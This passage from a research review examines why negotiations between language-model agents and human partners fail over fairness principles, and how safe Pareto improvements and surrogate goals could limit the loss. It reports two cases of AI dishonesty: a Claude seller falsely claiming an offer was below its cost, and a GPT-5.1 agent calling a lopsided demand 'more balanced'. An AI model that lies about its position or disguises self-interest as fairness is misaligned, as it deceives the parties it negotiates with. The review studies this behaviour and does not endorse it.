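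Differences in bargaining habits between companies' models also rarely prevented agreement. Liang and Xu's negotiations included matches between different companies' models, and only about 1% of all negotiations failed. When the models swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the division of the gains shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points. Unlike the LOLA agents, which kept to their own habits when paired with an unfamiliar agent, the language models adjusted, and one side got less.

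### Why their talks fail

When language models fail to agree, hidden information is often a possible cause. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6, but neither knew the other's figure. The seller falsely said an offer of 25 was below its cost. It later gave the same reason for refusing 26, which would have earned it 3.6. An observer who saw only the refusal might have thought the seller was refusing on principle.

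The table shows what was hidden in the main studies and what the agents were trying to achieve.

| Study | What an agent did not know about the other side | What the agents tried to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and colleagues, full information | Nothing about its costs or valuations | The largest gain for themselves |
| Liang and Xu | How much demand the buyer expected | The most profit |
| Qian and colleagues | How much the others valued most of the chips | The largest gain for themselves |
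| Zhang and colleagues | Its price limit, urgency and bargaining style | The best price |
| Liu and colleagues | Its price limit and preferences | A good contract for their own side |
| Oh and colleagues | The most the buyer would pay | A good purchase or sale |
| *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* | What it needed the resources for | Enough resources for their projects |

Private information could explain a failure in most of these studies. Full information removes that explanation, but failures can still occur without any conflict of principles. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously. When everyone knew all the costs and valuations, the agents could see how much there was to gain and tried to take more of it. Sellers asked for more, and most models' buyers offered less. Claude Opus 5.5's realised gains fell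 from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. The prices would have matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but too many of the demands were incompatible.

In another example, *GT-HarmBench* had two copies of a model choose without communicating in 141 scenarios with the structure of symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. On average, the copies reached one of the two good results only 47% of the time, slightly less often than if each had tossed its own coin. The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules recommend the same results in these scenarios, so a conflict between those rules cannot explain the failures.

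Bargaining can also fail because the proposer chooses a plan that someone has good reason to reject. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives who had to approve a plan unanimously. They approved all 37 proposed plans that benefited everyone. In the other 83 cases, the plan would have cost one group points, and that group's representative vetoed it. The proposer chose these plans even though half of the available plans would have helped everyone.

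*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, by Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), is the study that comes closest to testing fairness principles. Two copies of Gemma 3, a small model from Google, bargained over road space for self-driving cars and human drivers. Both knew how dense each kind of traffic was, but neither knew the other's instructions. They agreed about 30% of the time when both were told to get as much space as possible, and at least 99% of the time when both were told to be fair.

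The instructions did not say what "fair" meant. In 40 of the 45 traffic conditions, one kind of vehicle was more common than the other, so equal and proportional shares differed. The agents almost never clashed over which to use. They may have understood fairness the same way because they were copies of one model, or they may have been willing to compromise.

In all 330 failed negotiations, an agent raised its demand at least once after the other had pressured it or dismissed its position. This happened in 2.7% of the successful ones. In one failure, the agents' combined demands rose from 105% of the road in the first round to 142% in the fifth. Failed negotiations lasted longer, which gave the agents more chances to escalate, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

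The agents also lost fairly little by holding out. After five rounds without a deal, they received shares in proportion to traffic density. An agreement in the fifth round would have been worth no more in total than this fallback.

Negotiating agents may also invoke fairness without acting on it. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' trading games, a GPT-5.1 agent described its counteroffer as "more balanced" when it would have raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more equal deal. Researchers therefore have to look at what an agent refuses, as well as what it says, to find out whether it has a principle.

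### The experiment that is still missing

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give negotiating language models opposed division principles under complete information. Two designs come fairly close. In one, from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two models make simultaneous demands on a dollar for five rounds and see each other's reasoning after each round. But neither model has contributed anything to the dollar, so equal and proportional division do not conflict.

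*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes a negotiation over two goods that the agents value differently. They get 300 points in total if they split both goods equally, and 400 if each takes the good it values more. The negotiation would reveal a wasteful habit of splitting everything in half, but it would not make the main bargaining rules conflict, because the 400-point deal gives each agent 200 points and is the best deal under all of them.

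The joint project would be a better test. Researchers could proceed in four steps.

1. Train copies of one language model to follow equal division, equal gain or proportional division, using examples unrelated to the project. Train a fourth copy to care only about money. Do not teach any of them when to refuse a deal.
2. Check that each copy applies its principle both when it is the large contributor and when it is the small one.
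3. Pair every copy with every other in both roles. Tell them all the payoffs and each other's principles, and enforce any contract they sign.
4. Let some pairs negotiate freely and allow others only one simultaneous demand each. Count how often they fail to reach a deal.

Training would be better than telling an agent to refuse anything below 1,600, because that instruction would guarantee the refusal the experiment is meant to study. Telling a model which principle to care about may not work either, since Hosseini and Khanna's models did not follow such instructions consistently. Training can create incompatible conventions, as it already has in language models trained on American and Indian driving rules.

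If principles cause the failures, most failures should occur in the three combinations of principles whose demands add up to more than the total, and the same pairs should succeed when they swap principles. Pairs that care only about money would show how many failures to expect from bad guesses and hard bargaining alone.

Researchers could then change the contributions from 400 and 100 to 300 and 200, to see whether the agents follow a fixed rule or reach agreement more often when the gap is smaller. They could also take different companies' models without extra training, measure which principle each favours, and then have them bargain with each other. That would show whether the problem already exists among the agents that companies deploy, or arises only when researchers train agents to favour different principles.

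## How the loss can be limited while the principles stay apart

A and B can lose less than the 1,500 that a breakdown costs them, even if they never agree about fairness. B can accept A's terms some of the time, both can agree in advance to make a breakdown less harmful, or they can settle on a division that neither considers right. How well each method works depends on why the partners refuse a deal, so the methods also help test the earlier explanations.

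### Accepting an unfair deal some of the time

If you refuse every deal you consider unfair, you lose a lot with partners who sincerely disagree about fairness, but accepting every such deal invites exploitation. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think it should. In the post's example, you think each side should get 12, and each gets 8 without a deal. The other side thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. If you accept that, you give others a reason to adopt slanted ideas of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for them, because their slanted idea then leaves them with 1 less than the 12 you think is fair.

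Such a deal has to waste something. In *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the waste comes from the responder randomly refusing unfair offers. A responder who considers $5 out of $10 fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of 83%. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, so the expected payoff is $4.98, slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would bring.

In the joint project, suppose A asks for 1,600 and B, who believes in equal division, accepts with probability *q*. A gets 400 + 1,200*q* on average, which reaches 1,000 when *q* is one half. If B accepts slightly less often than that, A does better by asking for 1,000 in the first place. In general, if A asks for *x* and B thinks A should get *f*, B should accept with a probability just under

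(*f* − *a*) / (*x* − *a*)

The rule is lenient towards small differences. If A asks only for the equal-gain share of 1,150, B accepts almost 80% of the time.

| What the partners do | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always refuses 1,600 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| B accepts 1,600 half the time | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| B always accepts 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
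| Both make their demands, then B yields half the time and A a third of the time | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |

On average, B loses 150 and A loses 600 compared with B always accepting. In return, a partner who cares only about money has no reason to ask for more than 1,000. A partner who sincerely believes in proportional division may still ask for 1,600, but half of those deals now succeed.

B has to know what A can get elsewhere. If another partner would pay A 700, A would get 1,150 on average if B accepted half the time, and B would have to accept less than a third of the time to remove the temptation.

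People already refuse low offers often enough to make them unprofitable. In results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79% of offers of $4 out of $10, close to the rule's 83%. They accepted only 45% of $3 offers, although a rate of 71% would have been low enough to remove the proposer's gain. Yudkowsky points out that refusing this often may be useful when some responders accept low offers too readily. If most responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time, but more than one in 14 accepts them 90% of the time, a proposer who cannot tell the responders apart does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering an even split.

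### When both partners use the rule

A thinks B should get 400, so A accepts B's demand for 1,000 just under a third of the time. If both make their demands and then yield at these rates, A averages about 1,000 and B about 400, as in the last row of the table, which is what each thinks the other should have. The rates are the same as in the mixed equilibrium described earlier.

In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed adopting this result directly. A would get 1,000, B would get 400, and they would leave the remaining 600 unclaimed. This would avoid the risk of a breakdown, but A's principle would affect only B's payoff. Another commenter objected that A could then hurt B without losing anything, for instance by claiming that B deserves only 100.

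Yudkowsky's version avoids this by leaving each side with less when the other gets less than it considers fair. Suppose that for every 10 B accepts below its fair share, A must get at least 1 less than B thinks A should have, and A applies the same rule to B. The best deal they can both accept gives A about 933 and B about 333. If A claims that 1,800 is fair, B falls to about 111, but A also falls to about 911.

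### Where random refusal fails

The rule works only if a refusal is final. If A can ask for 1,600, and then for 1,000 if B refuses, A gets 1,300 on average. Commenters on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a 2024 post that defends the rule, raised this problem. B could refuse to consider a second offer, but would then miss good deals when A had learned something new and honestly wanted to reopen the talks. This limitation is serious because the students in Japan did best when they could keep revising their offers.

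The rule can also come too late to deter a demand. Replying to a comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni points out that the other side may have already committed itself, expecting a different policy. If A made a binding demand for 1,600 because it expected B to yield, B's rule cannot deter A, although it still saves half of the deals. A also has a reason to make the demand binding whatever B's policy is, in the hope that B will adapt.

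Even a B who can deter A may not want to use random refusal. It suits someone who would like to have the 400 but refuses it to discourage future low offers. But by the earlier estimates, the average person in B's position cares enough about fairness to prefer a breakdown to 400, and would be sorry whenever the rule required them to accept. Random refusal can therefore limit the loss when B refuses for deterrence, or when B is an agent whose designers can install the rule, but not when B refuses out of a strong dislike of unfair deals.

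### Replacing a fight with a peaceful separation

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to change what happens when the parties' demands clash without changing the demands themselves. An agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the bargaining would have gone. The parties therefore don't need to estimate how likely a breakdown is or agree on what is fair.

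In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. If both commissions send an army to claim it, the war is worth −3 to each country. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same choice as before under different labels, so they should make the same demands. If both claim the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, because an army could defeat an unarmed rival.

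Suppose a breakdown in the joint project leads to a fight in which each partner loses 200, leaving A with 200 and B with −100. If they agree beforehand to separate peacefully, they keep their 400 and 100, so together they lose 400 less in each breakdown.

Strict partners can sign this agreement too, because neither of their principles requires a fight. They still lose the 1,500 surplus.

### Why a milder breakdown can lead to more breakdowns

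The 400 is a clear gain only if the partners bargain as hard as before. A milder breakdown makes holding out more attractive to partners who care only about money. If breakdown means a fight, A should hold out only if B is more than 57% likely to yield, and B should hold out only if A is more than 45% likely to yield. If it means a peaceful separation, these thresholds fall to 50% and 33%.

In the mixed equilibrium, the partners yield at these rates, so ending the fights raises the share of talks that break down from 23% to 33%. A still gets 1,000 on average and B 400, so neither gains anything. If they kept yielding as often as they did when they expected a fight, each would gain about 47 on average.

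Strict partners don't have this problem, because they base their demands on their principles, regardless of how much they would lose in a fight. Flexible partners, with a fairness weight of 8, raise their demands only a little. The least A will accept rises from about 1,120 to 1,163, and the least B will accept from about 586 to 634, so they still have deals that both prefer to a breakdown. A safe Pareto improvement therefore works best when the parties sincerely insist on their principles, and worst when each is only gambling that the other will yield.

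One way to keep demands unchanged is to send an agent that treats the harmless outcome as if it were the harmful one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the next year. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried it with language models in 101 scenarios in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). In each scenario, someone threatened either to spend money to harm the model's user or to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both threats.

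Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods did much better. One was to train the model on examples, and the other was to split the task into three steps:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding harmful threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that does not mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

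The three-step method also changed the model's other behaviour least. The cases involved extortion rather than disputes about fairness, but they show that designers can get an agent to bargain over a harmless outcome almost as it would over a harmful one. The other side also has to believe that the agent will do so.

### When agents have a reason to take part

An agreement that makes everyone better off may still seem risky to join. DiGiovanni describes three worries. The other side might sign and then demand more, stay out and demand more from those who sign, or insist on a different improvement.

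*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when parties would still agree to limit the loss. In its model, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's code. Each program first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, each program offers a set of outcomes that are better for both sides than the clash, and the programs carry out one that appears in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the clash stands.

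They prove that a party never expects to lose by offering such outcomes, provided it believes the other will not punish it for doing so. Under similar assumptions, each party is also willing to offer enough to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff that side could get from any Pareto-optimal outcome. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, this guarantees the first player at least 2 and the second at least 1, instead of the nothing they get when they fail to coordinate. In the joint project, if the partners consider only divisions that return at least their contributions, the minimums are 400 and 100. They would get the same amounts by separating peacefully, so the guarantee prevents the fight but does not recover any of the surplus.

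The parties may have no reason to offer each other more than the minimum. If A also offered outcomes that gave B more than B's minimum, B could hold out for those and stop offering the ones A liked best. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when interests partly conflict, the parties could always hold beliefs that would leave them with only their minimums.

DiGiovanni has since identified weaknesses in this argument. One of the paper's programs offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The assumption about punishment may also fail if parties judge each other by a crude test, such as whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

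It is also unclear what each side has to verify about the other's demand. DiGiovanni considers two tests. The first is whether an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart signs. The second is whether it would have made that demand had it known in advance that the counterpart would not sign. An agent that demands 60% either way passes the first test. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, because the prospect of an agreement has made it greedier. Both tests require knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which is possible if others can read its code but very difficult with a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding approach, using promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards.

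### Selling the surplus to an outsider

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way to recover more than the cost of a fight. A and B would first agree to carry out the joint project whatever happens. They would then make their demands, and each would receive what those demands would normally have earned, so a clash would still pay A 400 and B 100. An outsider who had paid them in advance would get whatever is left of the 2,000.

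If the partners yield at the rates in the mixed equilibrium, the outsider gets 1,500 a third of the time and 600 a sixth of the time, which is worth 600 on average. If the outsider pays 600 for this and the partners split it equally, A averages 1,300 and B averages 700. Together they get the full 2,000, and their incentives in the bargaining are the same as before.

This depends on the partners making no other commitments before the sale and not learning the price until they have finished bargaining. The outsider must also have no influence on their demands.

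But it fails for strict partners. Everyone knows that their demands will clash, so the outsider would pay up to 1,500. Splitting the price equally would leave A with 1,150 and B with 850, which is the equal-gain division, and A would refuse it. To reach the shares they insist on, A would need 1,200 of the price and B 900. Together that is 600 more than the outsider would pay, the same shortfall as in the original dispute.

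The partners can renew their dispute over how to divide the money they save by not fighting. A peaceful separation gives each partner 200 of the 400 saved, but A could claim 320 in proportion to contributions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern in randomly generated games, where allowing payments between the parties created many more improvements but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

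### Settling on a middle principle

A and B can also compromise without either changing their mind about fairness. Equal gain is an obvious candidate because it lies between equal and proportional division, and the students in Japan often ended up with it. It would give A 1,150, which is 450 less than A asked for, and B 850, which is 150 less than B asked for.

A may consider 1,150 too one-sided. In the model of fairness preferences, A accepts this amount only if its weight on fairness is below about 7.4, so a flexible partner with a weight of 8 would narrowly refuse. Both would accept the point halfway between their demands, 1,300 for A and 700 for B, at weights up to about 13. The parties can therefore have a smaller version of the same dispute over which compromise to choose.

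Splitting the difference also rewards extreme claims. Each extra 100 that A claims raises A's share by 50, so claiming 1,900 instead of 1,600 would raise it from 1,300 to 1,450. B has the same incentive. The most each could claim without making the other prefer a breakdown is 1,900 for A and 1,600 for B. If both claim these amounts, the halfway point gives A 1,150 and B 850. This is the equal-gain division again, and the partners' principles no longer affect the result. If B exaggerated this much but A still honestly claimed 1,600, A would get only 1,000.

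A fixed rule of equal gain is harder to manipulate, because it depends on the total and the contributions, not on what anyone claims. But it still has the problem Yudkowsky identified. If B would insist on 1,000 each with a partner who believed in equal division, but accepts 850 from one who believes in proportional division, A gains 150 by claiming to believe in proportional division. AI agents equipped with several principles have a similar weakness, since a partner that accepts only its favourite principle will get its way. B could remove the incentive by accepting equal gain slightly less than 80% of the time, but then bargaining would break down in about one case in five.

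Compromise is safer if people have to keep the same principle when their roles change. Suppose B's side always believes in equal division and the partners split any difference, including money that neither has claimed. Someone who professes proportional division gets 1,300 instead of 1,000 as the large contributor, but 700 instead of 1,000 as the small one. If they are equally likely to have either role, they gain nothing on average by misstating their view. This might be true of business partners who take turns financing projects, but an employer and a union never change roles.
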